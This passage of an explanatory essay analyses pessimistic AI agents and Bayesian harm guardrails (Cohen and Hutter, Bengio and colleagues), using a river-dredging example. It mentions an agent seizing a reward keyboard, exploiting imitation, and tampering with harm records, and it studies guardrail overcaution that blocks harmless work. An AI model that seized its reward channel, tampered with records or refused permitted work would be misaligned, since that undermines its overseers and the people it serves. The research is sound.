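The agent can defer to a mentor instead of choosing an action itself. Alongside its world-models, it keeps a set of mentor-models, each a guess at how the mentor behaves, and updates their probabilities whenever the mentor acts. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive number, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's best worst-case value is exactly 0, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition.

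The random number makes the planner more likely to defer when the mentor might gain more. One distribution that Cohen and Hutter suggest is uniform between 0 and 2, so a gap of 0.3 gives a 15% chance of deferring. Suppose the planner already knows what its mentor would do, and β is 0.9995, so it admits all four hypotheses. Its own plan is then no change, with a worst-case value of 0.5.

| What the mentor would choose | Chance that the planner defers at each decision |
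|---|---|
| A: full dredging | 24% |
| B: partial works | 15% |
| C: no change | 0% |

A planner with a moderate mentor therefore does not stay frozen, because about once in seven decisions it hands over to the mentor, who carries out partial works. Hypothesis 4 still determines everything the planner does on its own. It does not prevent the mentor from acting, because the planner judges the mentor by a hypothesis drawn according to probability, which nine times in ten is hypothesis 1.

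Two opposed extreme hypotheses cause a three-way tie under the plain worst-case rule. The zero condition settles this tie too, because Cohen and Hutter's agent would ask its mentor in that case.

### The precedent theorem

The agent's main safety result concerns an event E, which Cohen and Hutter define as a set of histories that each end in an action. "The planner has just ordered the whole channel dredged" is an event in this sense. The Probably Respecting Precedent theorem puts a lower bound on the chance that, over its whole lifetime, the agent never makes E happen for the first time:

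$$P(\text{agent never causes } E \text{ first}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

The true world-model is μ, and its prior probability is w(μ). The constant c_E is the prior probability of one particular alternative, relative to that of μ. The mentor may still cause E, and the theorem does not guarantee anything about what the agent does after that.

The proof turns on the alternative, a twin of the true model, and goes like this.

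1. Take the true model and change one thing: once E happens, the reward is 0 for ever. Until then the twin matches the true model exactly.
2. The twin is already among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter let the class contain every world-model that a program can compute within chosen limits of time and memory. Running the true model and also checking at each step for E stays within those limits, as long as E is cheap enough to check.
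3. While E has not happened, the two models have predicted every observation and every reward equally well. Bayes' rule therefore never moves them apart, and the twin's probability stays at c_E times the true model's.
4. The true model is unlikely ever to lose much probability. The chance that its posterior at any time falls to a hundredth of its prior is at most 1 in 100, and likewise for any other fraction.
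5. If the twin's probability is above 1 − β, the agent must have admitted it, because the other models together could not reach a total of β.
6. With the twin in the set, any plan that causes E at once has a worst-case value of 0. The agent picks another plan if one has a positive worst case. If none does, the zero condition holds and the mentor decides.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to describe E or even think of it. From the start, the class contains a twin for every event that a computer can check within the limits. In Lavaland, by contrast, the robot's protection depended on some sampled reward functions happening to penalise lava.

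The price appears when we put in numbers. Suppose the true model's prior is 0.01, the twin is 2^20 (about a million) times less probable than the true model, and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure. Then

$$1-\beta \;\le\; 0.01 \times 2^{-20} \times 0.01 \;\approx\; 9.5\times 10^{-11}$$

so β has to be about 0.9999999999. At β = 0.99, which sounds cautious, the bound comes to 1 − 1,048,576, and a probability is always at least that.

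Cohen and Hutter point out that the factor w(μ) is less of a problem than it looks, because designers can let the mentor act for a long time first and use the resulting posterior as the new prior. Raising the true model's probability from 0.01 to 0.9 relaxes the requirement on 1 − β by a factor of 90, to about 9 in a billion. But the twin's factor of 2^-20 does not change, because data that E has not yet affected provide no evidence for or against the twin.

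### The bound depends on how simple an event is

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of twin, with a prior that halves a model's probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. The twin's penalty then depends on how many bits it takes to describe E and the change of behaviour that follows, and a figure like 2^-20 corresponds to a description of 20 bits. Twenty bits can pick one item from a list of about a million, but a program that recognises the destruction of a river's last spawning ground would need far more. If the description took 100 bits, 1 − β would have to be below about 10^-34.

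The formula does not include the severity of E. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a twin can do no worse than set the reward to 0 forever, and it does so whether E is a paper cut or a massacre. An agent with a very high β is equally reluctant to cause either if the two have equally short descriptions and neither has happened before. A catastrophe with a long description gets less protection than a trivial event with a short one.

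In the squeezed table, hypotheses 3 and 4 are both twins of hypothesis 1. Hypothesis 3 agrees with it about partial works and no change but gives 0 after full dredging, while hypothesis 4 agrees with it only about no change and gives 0 after any disturbance. If hypothesis 1 is true, each twin has 1/900 of its probability, and a 1% failure chance requires 1 − β to be at most 0.00001. The planner already admits both twins at β = 0.999, but making 1 − β 100 times smaller covers the chance that misleading evidence later lowers the probability of hypothesis 1 and its twins. The theorem then guarantees that the planner will not be the first to dredge the channel, as we wanted, but also that it will not be the first to disturb the river at all.

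At β = 0.9999999999 this happens on a much larger scale. The argument for keeping one twin in the set also applies to the twin for every other event with as short a description, and there can be up to about a million descriptions of 20 bits. Some of these events will be grave, but most will be trivial, like working on a date divisible by 37. A simplicity prior may even favour the wrong hypothesis, since "never disturb a river" is shorter than "never destroy the particular thing in this channel that people would miss". If hypothesis 3 needed five more bits than hypothesis 4, it would be 1/32 as probable, and every β that guaranteed hypothesis 3 a place in the set would also guarantee hypothesis 4 a place.

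Cohen and Hutter prove that, with the same probability as in the theorem, an unprecedented event is never a useful step towards anything the agent wants, because the twin gives 0 to every future that contains it. This protects the agent from far-fetched hypotheses that promise extreme gains in return for drastic action, but hypotheses that impose extreme prohibitions can still dominate its decisions.

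### What a precedent does to hypothesis 4

The proof keeps the twin under consideration only while E has not happened. If E happens and the reward afterwards is not 0, the twin's prediction was false and its probability drops to 0. This lets the planner tell hypotheses 3 and 4 apart, which no cutoff on their probabilities could do.

Suppose the planner has β = 0.9995 and a mentor who favours partial works. Within a few decisions it defers, the mentor carries out the works, and the planner observes a reward of about 0.8. Hypothesis 4 predicted 0, so it drops out. Hypothesis 3 predicted 0.8, as hypothesis 1 did, so it stays. The planner now admits hypothesis 3 and the surviving ordinary hypotheses. Across these, the worst value is 0 for full dredging, 0.5 for no change, and at least 0.75 for partial works. From then on, the planner chooses partial works without deferring.

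This is the best result so far in the river example, and it comes from evidence. But it required somebody to disturb the river before the planner was willing to, the reward to reveal whether that was wrong, and hypothesis 4 to imply that the mentor's act was wrong. If hypothesis 4 instead implied that only disturbances larger than any so far were wrong, the mentor's works would provide no evidence against it.

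The choice of mentor also matters. If the mentor would always leave the river alone, the planner expects no gain from asking, never gets the evidence, and does nothing for as long as hypothesis 4 stays in the set. A mentor who would dredge the whole channel, unaware of the precious thing in it, is worse. Even after an earlier official's partial works have eliminated hypothesis 4, the planner has about a 12% chance of handing over to this mentor at each decision, so the chance that the channel gets dredged within ten decisions is about 71%. If hypothesis 3 is true, the dredging causes the harm, but the theorem still holds because the mentor acted rather than the agent.

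Cohen and Hutter base their guarantee on pessimism instead of on a mentor who intervenes, because they think a mentor might not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster. They do think we might trust a mentor not to take such a sequence of actions by accident, since it would have to be complex. That is reasonable for a failure that takes a thousand precise steps, but much less so for dredging, which people do all the time.

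### Matching the mentor in the long run

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the cautious agent's own policy is in the long run at least as valuable as the policy of the mentor advising it, while the probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to 0.

The proof relies on the idea that each model in the class either loses its probability or comes to agree with the true model about what the agent's own behavior will lead to. If a model that kept a positive probability predicted that the mentor would do better than the agent, the agent would keep deferring, and the mentor's actions would produce the data to test that prediction. Models can keep disagreeing about actions that nobody takes, so hypothesis 3 can survive indefinitely in a planner that never dredges.

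The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one toy example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads always gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time whatever β is. An observer could therefore always tell the two apart, so raising β does not turn the agent into a copy of its mentor.

An agent could instead imitate its mentor, and Cohen and Hutter concede that an imitator could be expected to reach the mentor's level too. But imitation can fail in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study agents that developers keep close to a predictive model of a trusted person, as they do with language models. In an unprecedented situation, a Bayesian predictor has to give some probability to simple behaviour that the trusted person would never show, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit that. They propose an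 imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but say that it is intractable and that they lack the tools to test it.

None of the performance results sets a time limit, so an agent could defer for a century and still satisfy the theorem. Cohen and Hutter would have liked finite bounds, but total regret, the amount an agent loses by learning as it goes, cannot be bounded in general environments because some contain traps the agent cannot escape.

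Meanwhile, new events keep arriving. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with the makers of self-driving cars, who still meet unprecedented road conditions after collecting enormous datasets. For the pessimistic planner, some of these events will be unavoidable, such as the first day of the programme's tenth year. If the set includes a twin that gives 0 from that day onwards, every option scores 0 and the mentor has to decide. Once the day passes with an ordinary reward, the twin drops out. Cohen and Hutter show that the zero condition holds only finitely often, provided that the real reward never falls below some small positive amount, but with β near 1 that number could be very large.

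The theorem and the performance results assume that the true world-model is in the class. This is a mild assumption if the class contains every computable model, but then nobody can calculate the posterior. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write that Bayesian approaches have two awkward requirements, a prior that contains the truth or something near it and an environment simple enough for the agent to compute the posterior. They note that a finite list of environments meets both but is unrealistic in many settings. For a planner with a short list of value hypotheses, the first requirement fails. The precious thing in the river has a twin in the list only if the list includes a model that is right about everything else.

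### The god who hates Tuesday ferries

In a later essay, *Safety Cases for Pessimism*, Cohen describes a version that developers could train. A learned adversary looks for the world-model that gives the agent the lowest rewards while still fitting the observed data nearly as well as the best model. The agent then practises in the adversary's world-model. A limit on how much worse the adversary's model may fit than the best one replaces β. This limit is a relative cutoff, like the one the Bayesian harm guardrail uses.

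His main example concerns lying. Suppose every lie in the training data led to the minimum reward. The most probable world-model may be that only lies people can recognise are punished. But a model in which every lie is punished also fits the data, so the adversary can select it. In practice, the agent then finds that it gains nothing from subtle lies, including ones no human has ever had to deal with.

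The same freedom lets the adversary invent prohibitions, such as Cohen's example that God might hate people who take ferries on Tuesdays. If the adversary can find a plausible story in which each available action ends badly, the agent cannot act. The essay has four replies to this problem, and the river hypotheses are a fair test of them.

Developers can add training data in which ordinary conduct turned out fine, which then constrains the adversary. This works against hypothesis 4 for the same reason that the mentor's partial works did, but it leaves hypothesis 3 in place because nobody has dredged this channel. More ordinary data does not help against a ban on something new. For example, the hypothesis that a god hates passengers on a ferry route opening next Tuesday is consistent with every crossing so far. Data also fails when the harm never shows up in the reward. If God's displeasure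 appears only after death, we should expect a thousand uneventful Tuesday crossings whether or not the hypothesis is true.

An agent can be pessimistic about chosen questions only. For example, a developer with a dataset of truths and lies can make the agent assume the worst about "Am I telling a lie right now?" and weigh the ferry question by ordinary expected value. For the river, the planner could assume the worst about whether the works destroy something precious and average over everything else. It would then choose partial works with the squeezed values, but still no change with the original values, because hypothesis 4 dominates the average. So this reply depends on having already limited the stakes.

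It also depends on who writes the question. Someone who holds hypothesis 4 would say that an undisturbed river is precious and that partial works destroy it. Hypothesis 3 is by definition about something nobody listed, so a developer who wrote narrow questions, such as ones about drinking water or property, would leave it out.

Developers can look for ways to make the undesirable models more complex, then lower the pessimism until the adversary can no longer choose them. Cohen thinks this could exclude the ferry hypothesis, which has to specify a god, a grudge and a timetable. The method suits hypothesis 4 poorly, since that hypothesis is about as simple as a prohibition can be. Lowering the pessimism would probably exclude hypothesis 3 first.

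**Failing by inaction.** If pessimism hampers the agent too much, the essay calls this a "graceful failure, rather than a catastrophic one". That is true by stipulation in the river example, because making no change is worth 0 under every hypothesis and the residents lose only a benefit of 5 to 10 points. It would be false if the town floods without the works. The admitted set should then include a hypothesis on which inaction is disastrous, and if it also contained hypothesis 4, no option would have a good worst case. Whether the agent failed gracefully would then depend on the mentor.

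### When nobody observes the value

The precedent removed hypothesis 4 because the planner saw a reward after the mentor's works. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the agent always sees its reward, and getting that reward is by definition its goal. The residents of a river valley don't automatically supply a number that shows how well the planner is serving what they value. If the planner gets no such signal, partial works without apparent consequences leave hypotheses 1, 3 and 4 exactly as probable as before.

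The mentor's choice would not help by itself either. The agent learns about the mentor from the mentor's actions and about the world from observations and rewards, and it keeps the two sets of beliefs separate. If a resident calmly orders partial works, this agent does not take her choice as evidence that partial works are acceptable, although an agent in an assistance game would.

Plaut and colleagues analyse an agent that never observes its payoffs. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. It learns only by asking a mentor, who shows what they would do. In general, any algorithm that asks the mentor less and less often over time is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor could avoid it with certainty.

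They get a positive result by adding assumptions. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is learnable in a standard technical sense. The mentor's action in one situation must also be nearly as good in a similar one, with a loss of at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Under these conditions, the agent's shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking for help both go to 0. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on the same idea. Its agent acts by itself in situations close to ones it has asked about and otherwise asks for help.

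These designs use similarity to what the mentor has done in place of the probabilities of value hypotheses. Hypothesis 4 doesn't affect the agent's choices, because a mentor who regularly carries out partial works has shown it that they are normal on such rivers. Hypothesis 3 is covered if the precious thing makes this river look different from the others in the features the agent perceives, because the agent would then ask the mentor. If the river looks like any other, the agent will dredge if the mentor usually dredges. When the agent does ask, the quality of the answer depends on how well the mentor knows the river.

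### Safe settings and useful settings

In an informal appendix, Cohen and Hutter consider how pessimistic an agent can be and still be useful. They suggest that a 99% pessimistic agent should be able to act on any pattern that the evidence makes at least 99% likely to be real. They think people often miss such patterns, so the agent would probably do better than a human mentor.

Cohen and Hutter also give an example in which a moderate β might be enough. Suppose an operator types the agent's reward on a keyboard. On one hypothesis, the reward is whatever somebody types, so the best plan is to seize the keyboard. On another, the reward reflects how satisfied the operators are, so seizing the keyboard scores badly. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing it to find out which is true. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses would not try, because it goes by the lower value.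 Cohen and Hutter present this as plausible motivation and do not claim to have settled the question.

A β of 0.99 may well include the satisfaction hypothesis, which is not improbable, but it can exclude an improbable hypothesis about a catastrophic harm. At β = 0.99, the river planner admits only hypotheses 1 and 2, so it dredges the channel and destroys whatever was in it. The theorem needs a β with about ten nines to guard against even a 20-bit event. The argument from unnoticed patterns doesn't carry over to that setting, since people rarely have evidence that makes anything 99.99999999% certain.

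Cohen acknowledged this when he presented the design, writing that he did not know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that made him confident it was safe, and that at such a level it might never become much better than a human. With a higher β, the agent also needs more observations before it starts to act. This might be tolerable for the river, because a planner that mostly asks its mentor and occasionally does partial works is still some use to the town. Its record on hypothesis 3 would then be roughly the mentor's.

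## The Bayesian harm guardrail, which compares each theory with the more probable ones

Cohen and Hutter's agent uses its admitted set to choose what to do, whereas a guardrail only allows or refuses actions that another system proposes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025) describes a guardrail that refuses an action if any sufficiently plausible theory assigns the action a probability of harm above a risk limit. A theory is a full account of what the system will observe, together with a probability of harm for each action in each situation.

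The paper argues for a check that runs every time the system acts, because nobody can test a system in every possible situation, and finding no misbehaviour in a test doesn't guarantee that none will occur later. Developers need a process that produces data about harm, but they don't have to write down a rule that defines it. The paper leaves building that process to future work.

### Giving the minority a veto

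Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee of wise people. The members' theories all fit the evidence equally well, and one theory is correct, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine of ten members put the risk of an action at 1% and the tenth puts it at 80%. The average is 8.9%, so a guardrail that averages the estimates and has a 10% limit would allow the action, even if the tenth member is right and the real risk is 80%. Using the highest estimate avoids this mistake, because it can't be lower than the correct member's estimate.

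*Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, the announcement of a talk by Bengio, raises the problem even for a system with a perfect posterior, if the true theory is in the minority in its predictions of harm.

Theories aren't equally plausible, and if any theory could block an action, a single implausible one could block every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore let a theory block an action only if it has enough posterior probability.

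### The alpha cutoff

The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It then compares each theory with the running total up to and including that theory, and keeps the theory if it holds at least a share α of the total:

$$P(i_n \mid Z) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(i_m \mid Z)$$

Here i_n is the nth most probable theory and Z is the data so far. When α is 1, only the most probable theory passes, and lowering α admits more. The running total grows down the list while the individual probabilities shrink, so once one theory fails, every less probable theory fails too. For α above 0, the set of passing theories is finite even if the list of theories is infinite.

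The running total can't exceed 1, so every theory with probability α or more passes. The rule differs from a fixed threshold mainly when belief is spread out. In the earlier case of 2,000 equally probable hypotheses, a threshold of 0.001 admits none and Cohen and Hutter's cutoff admits nearly all. The alpha cutoff at 0.001 admits 1,000, because the nth theory holds 1/n of the running total, but the tie-break alone decides which 1,000 pass.

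When a few theories hold most of the probability, as in the river example, the alpha cutoff works almost like a fixed threshold. With α at 0.00102, a survey that only weakens hypothesis 2 can therefore switch the plan from full dredging to no change.

### Why the true theory stays in the set

The evidence can count against the true theory by chance, and the guarantee depends on how often this happens. The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability, which rises when the evidence counts against that theory.

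Suppose the true theory, that a coin is fair, has a probability of 0.1, and a rival theory with a probability of 0.9 predicts heads nine times in ten. The reciprocal of the true theory's probability starts at 10. After heads, the true theory's probability falls to about 0.058 and the reciprocal rises to 17.2. After tails, the probability rises to about 0.357 and the reciprocal falls to 2.8. Because the coin is fair, the two results are equally likely, so the expected reciprocal after the flip is the average of 17.2 and 2.8, which is still 10.

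This is not a feature of the chosen numbers. If p is the true theory's current probability, the reciprocal after an observation z is

$$\frac{1}{p'} = \frac{\sum_j p_j P_j(z)}{p\,P_*(z)}$$

where P_* is the true theory's prediction and the sum runs over all theories. To average over observations, we weight each one by how often it really occurs, which is also P_*(z). The two cancel, and what remains adds up to at most 1/p. The reciprocal therefore never rises on average, whatever the rival theories predict. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale.

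A positive quantity that never rises on average is unlikely ever to grow to many times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that the share ever reaches 20 times today's price is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise an investor could expect a profit by buying now and selling if it reached that price. Ville's inequality is the precise form of this result. It implies that the true theory's posterior probability has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 5% of its prior. Cohen and Hutter's proof relies on the same fact.

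The guarantee then needs only two more steps. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory's posterior never drops below α, so the guardrail always admits it. And if the true theory is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true one:

$$h_*(x) \;\le\; \max_{i \in S} h_i(x)$$

Here h_i(x) is the probability of harm that theory i assigns to an action x in its situation, given the data so far, h_* is the probability that the true theory assigns, and S is the admitted set. The bound holds for all times and actions simultaneously, even when the system's choices change the data it sees. With δ = 0.05, there is a 95% chance that the guardrail never allows an action whose true risk is above the limit.

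The pessimistic agent needed a false theory, the twin of the true one, to stay in its set. The guardrail needs only the true theory, so the extra penalty for the twin's complexity no longer applies. But the true theory must now include the harm, so if dredging destroys something precious, the relevant prior is that of hypothesis 3 rather than hypothesis 1.

To set α, designers need a lower bound on the prior of a theory they can't identify. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum note on this bound, asks whether anyone can enforce the conditions of such a guarantee without assuming what it was meant to establish. In the river example, the answer depends on which case the guarantee should cover. With δ = 0.05, an α just below 0.045 is enough if hypothesis 1 is true, but in that case dredging is harmless. Protection if hypothesis 3 is true requires an α below 0.00005, and hypothesis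 4 enters the set long before α gets that low.

### Multiplying probability by harm

Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that needs no cutoff. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is never more than

$$\sup_i \frac{P(i \mid Z)\; h_i(x)}{\delta\, P(i^*)}$$

where P(i*) is the true theory's prior. The bound multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability, so a theory loses influence gradually as it becomes less probable. Yet the division by δP(i*) makes the result very large when the true theory started out improbable.

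For full dredging (A), hypotheses 3 and 4 give the largest product, 0.001 each. If we treat the table as the prior and hypothesis 1 as true, we divide by 0.045 and get a bound of about 2.2%, so a 10% limit would allow the dredging. If hypothesis 3 is true, we divide by 0.00005 and get a bound of 20, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Partial works (B) have the same bounds because hypothesis 4 gives the same product for them. Bengio and colleagues prefer the cutoff, though they warn that finding the set of hypotheses it admits is much harder than approximating the posterior.

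They also give a simpler result for data that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The posterior then converges on the true theory, so eventually the theory with the highest posterior probability times harm probability puts the risk at least as high as it really is. The proof requires that no two theories make the same predictions about the data. Hypotheses 1 and 3 make the same predictions until someone dredges, so the planner could never distinguish them by surveying an undredged river.

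### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a small bandit problem, in which an agent plays a gambling machine with ten levers, called arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists is a candidate theory, and all start out equally probable. A pull pays one point for each paying feature of the arm, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a payment exceeds a fixed level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. That level is roughly the best arm's average payment, so profit conflicts with safety by design. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and the agent favours arms that it expects to pay well.

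Each guardrail removes the arms whose estimated risk of explosion is above the limit, and the episode ends if no arm remains. The paper reports averages over 10,000 episodes for several limits.

| Guardrail | Harm probability compared with the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true theory's | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 10% |
| Averaging | The average over all theories, weighted by posterior | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than cheating |
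| Highest product | That of the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability | About as conservative as the alpha cutoff with a low α |
| Alpha cutoff | The highest in the admitted set | Depends strongly on α |

Even the cheating guardrail, which knows the true theory, fails at a 10% limit because small risks add up. An agent that took a 10% risk of death on each of 25 pulls would have about a 93% chance of dying.

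With α close to 1, the alpha guardrail rarely blocked an arm and the agent often died. The extra risk raised its reward up to a point, but at a 10% limit the agent died so early that its reward began to fall. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked nearly every arm, so deaths and reward were both low, even at the higher limits. Intermediate values performed much like averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, sometimes the reverse. No setting of α was clearly better than averaging.

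A guarantee with δ = 0.05 would require α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At that level all 1,024 theories are in the set before the first pull. We calculate from the set-up that the explosion level is about 4.1 points, and that an arm with three features would have about a 13% chance of exceeding it if all three gave reward. With a 10% limit, the guardrail therefore blocks every arm with three or more features. Only about one arm in 18 has fewer, so in roughly 57% of episodes the guardrail blocks all ten arms and the agent never pulls one.

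The paper also measures how often the highest estimate in the set exceeds the true risk, using an agent that pulls arms at random and never dies. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, a bound that falls to zero when α reaches about 0.001. At larger α, the actual frequency was well above the bound, but the overestimates came from the less dangerous arms, where they matter least. For arms with a true risk of 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk when α was large. A likely reason is that a large α admits only a few leading theories. Arms this risky have rewards near the top of the range, and a theory that fits a handful of noisy pulls will more often predict an ordinary reward than one that high.

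The experiment is a fair test of the trade-off in α, but it provides little evidence about tail harms, because the true theory starts out no less probable than any other and every pull gives evidence about it. Nothing in the bandit resembles hypothesis 3, which ordinary experience can't confirm or refute.

### The river with harm as yes or no

To apply the guardrail to the river, we have to define harm. Suppose it means a loss of 1,000 points or more. The probability of harm is then 0 for every option under hypotheses 1 and 2, 1 for full dredging under hypothesis 3, and 1 for both kinds of works under hypothesis 4. Suppose also that the risk limit is 10% and that the planner picks the allowed option that does best under the two ordinary hypotheses.

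| α | Hypotheses admitted | Options allowed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above about 0.098 | 1 | A, B, C | A |
| Between 0.001001 and 0.098 | 1 and 2 | A, B, C | A |
| Between 0.001 and 0.001001 | 1, 2 and either 3 or 4 | B and C, or only C | B or C |
| 0.001 or below | All four | C | C |

The pattern is the same as before, with partial works appearing only in a narrow range that depends on the tie-break. Under the guardrail, however, the size of a hypothesis's loss no longer matters. Hypothesis 4 would have the same effect whether it put the loss at 1,000 points or a trillion. A larger loss can't offset a low probability, so an extreme hypothesis can no longer outweigh the others as it does under expected value. It can still dominate the decision if it is admitted, because one veto is enough.

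Moving the line that defines harm can't separate the two hypotheses either. If harm meant a loss of 100,000 points or more, hypothesis 3 would no longer count as a warning, because its loss is only 10,000, but hypothesis 4 would still rule out everything. A yes-or-no definition of harm also produces odd comparisons between risks. Under a 10% limit on the probability of harm, a theory that gives dredging a 9% chance of destroying the whole town doesn't rule out dredging, but a theory that makes a loss of exactly 1,000 points certain does.

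The averaging guardrail instead puts the harm probability at 0.2% for full dredging and 0.1% for partial works, because the dredging is harmful under both improbable hypotheses and the partial works only under hypothesis 4. A risk limit between those figures allows the partial works and refuses the dredging. Like the 0.15% quantile, this works only if the designers happen to choose a limit in a narrow range, and in practice they wouldn't know where that range was.

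### The open problem of overcaution

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. Some simple theories may condemn harmless actions and still fit the data, however much there is. They ask whether anyone can bound how much this hampers the agent, and tentatively suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design. In the river example, that would help against hypothesis 4 only if the data record whether the mentor's works did harm.

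*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on when people can justifiably rely on AI systems, shows why a cleverer guardrail won't solve this by itself. It considers a guard that accepts an event only if the event is acceptable in every possible world that would produce the same observation. For a given set of worlds, no other guard that avoids all false acceptances accepts more. Adding worlds to the set can never increase what the guard accepts. A guard can avoid both false acceptances and false rejections only if worlds that produce the same observation never differ in what is acceptable.

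The river fails this last condition. A planner that has never dredged sees the same things under hypothesis 1 as under hypothesis 3, but the two hypotheses differ on whether dredging is harmful. Any guardrail that uses only those observations must sometimes refuse harmless dredging or allow harmful dredging. That theorem concerns certainty, not probability, but the alpha guardrail works in much the same way when its risk limit is very low. Reducing overcaution without missing real harms therefore requires either evidence that distinguishes the hypotheses or good reasons to drop some of them.

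The evidence can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about whether harm has occurred with a theory about whether the system has recorded harm. While the recording works properly, the two make the same predictions and keep the same relative probability. If the recording fails, the data still come from the record, so they count against the theory about actual harm, perhaps dramatically. For example, if dredging destroys something that nobody had catalogued and nobody files a complaint, the records would suggest that the dredging was safe.

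The proposed remedy is a low α, which with high probability keeps both theories in the set until the first failure. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then block the first act of tampering. However, a low α also makes the guardrail overcautious.

### Measuring harm against abstaining

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a guardrail that doesn't use an admitted set. Its core is a predictor called the Scientist AI, which training pushes towards the Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. People specify a harmful event H, and the guardrail compares the probability of H if the system releases an answer with the probability if it abstains:

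$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{abstain}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The system withholds the answer if Δ reaches a trigger level. To avoid infinite values, the guardrail first adjusts any probability very close to 0 or 1 so that it is a small fixed distance from that limit. The same comparison can apply to an agent's actions if there is a conservative default, which for the river is to leave it unchanged.

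In the 2024 design, an admitted theory has a full veto, whatever its probability. The 2026 design combines all interpretations into a single posterior, so an interpretation under which an action is harmful adds to Q(H) only in proportion to its own probability. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues require that the predictor not confidently rule out the intended meaning of a statement unless the data do. They argue that a dangerous interpretation then pushes the guardrail towards withholding by itself. How strongly it pushes depends on its probability and on how risky abstaining is.

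Suppose a chance b of harm exists whatever the planner does, and a group of interpretations with total probability p makes harm certain if it acts. Acting then multiplies the odds of harm by

$$1 + \frac{p}{b\,(1-p)}$$

p is 0.001 for partial works, from hypothesis 4, and 0.002 for full dredging, from hypotheses 3 and 4. Suppose the planner refuses anything that at least doubles the odds.

| Chance of harm with no change | B multiplies the odds by | A multiplies the odds by | Works allowed |
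|---|---|---|---|
| 0, moved up to one in a million | About 1,000 | About 2,000 | Neither |
| 0.15% | 1.67 | 2.34 | B only |
| 1% | 1.10 | 1.20 | Both |

With this trigger, an interpretation can stop an action roughly when its probability is higher than the background risk, so the design still has a cutoff, set by the risk of doing nothing. In a valley where doing nothing is nearly free of risk, hypothesis 4 blocks all works even at a probability of one in a hundred thousand. In a valley that already has a 1% chance of grave harm, the planner dredges the channel despite hypothesis 3. Only a background risk between about 0.1% and 0.2% leads to partial works, and the town's flood record doesn't make hypothesis 3 more or less credible.

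The comparison helps when inaction is dangerous. Suppose the town has a 10% chance of a disastrous flood without works and a 1% chance with them. Partial works would reduce the total risk to about 1.1% and full dredging to about 1.2%, so the guardrail allows both. The worst-case rule could reject inaction because of the flood and reject the works because of hypothesis 4. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that their framework assumes withholding is the conservative option and that cases where abstaining carries risk need separate analysis.

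Steps that each pass the guardrail can still add up to a large increase in the odds of harm. If each of ten stages of dredging nearly doubles the odds, every stage passes, but together they multiply the odds by almost 1,024. The authors acknowledge that releases can combine in this way, so they assume a separate limit on the whole course of deployment, which developers would have to check or enforce by other means.

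Two further gaps concern the interpretations. First, people have to choose H, which the paper calls a difficult normative question and leaves unresolved. It adds that identifying a harmful event well enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem. Second, it is unclear how to assign a probability to a claim like "disturbing a river is an immense wrong". The system records that a resident made this remark, without treating the remark as true. But the accuracy argument covers only claims that are definitely true or false, and the paper doesn't guarantee that the predictor will converge on moral truth. If moral claims are neither true nor false, the argument doesn't support any particular probability for hypothesis 4.

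The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a predictor that departs from the posterior in the coordinated way needed to cause serious harm. The theorem depends on assumptions about how rare such predictors are, which the authors support with informal arguments, not experiments. It also measures danger by the posterior rather than the unknown truth, and the authors leave open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. A predictor that correctly reports a posterior probability of 0.001 for hypothesis 3 can therefore count as safe under the theorem, even if it lets a planner dredge the channel and hypothesis 3 turns out to be true.

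## Why every rule for tiny probabilities has a cost

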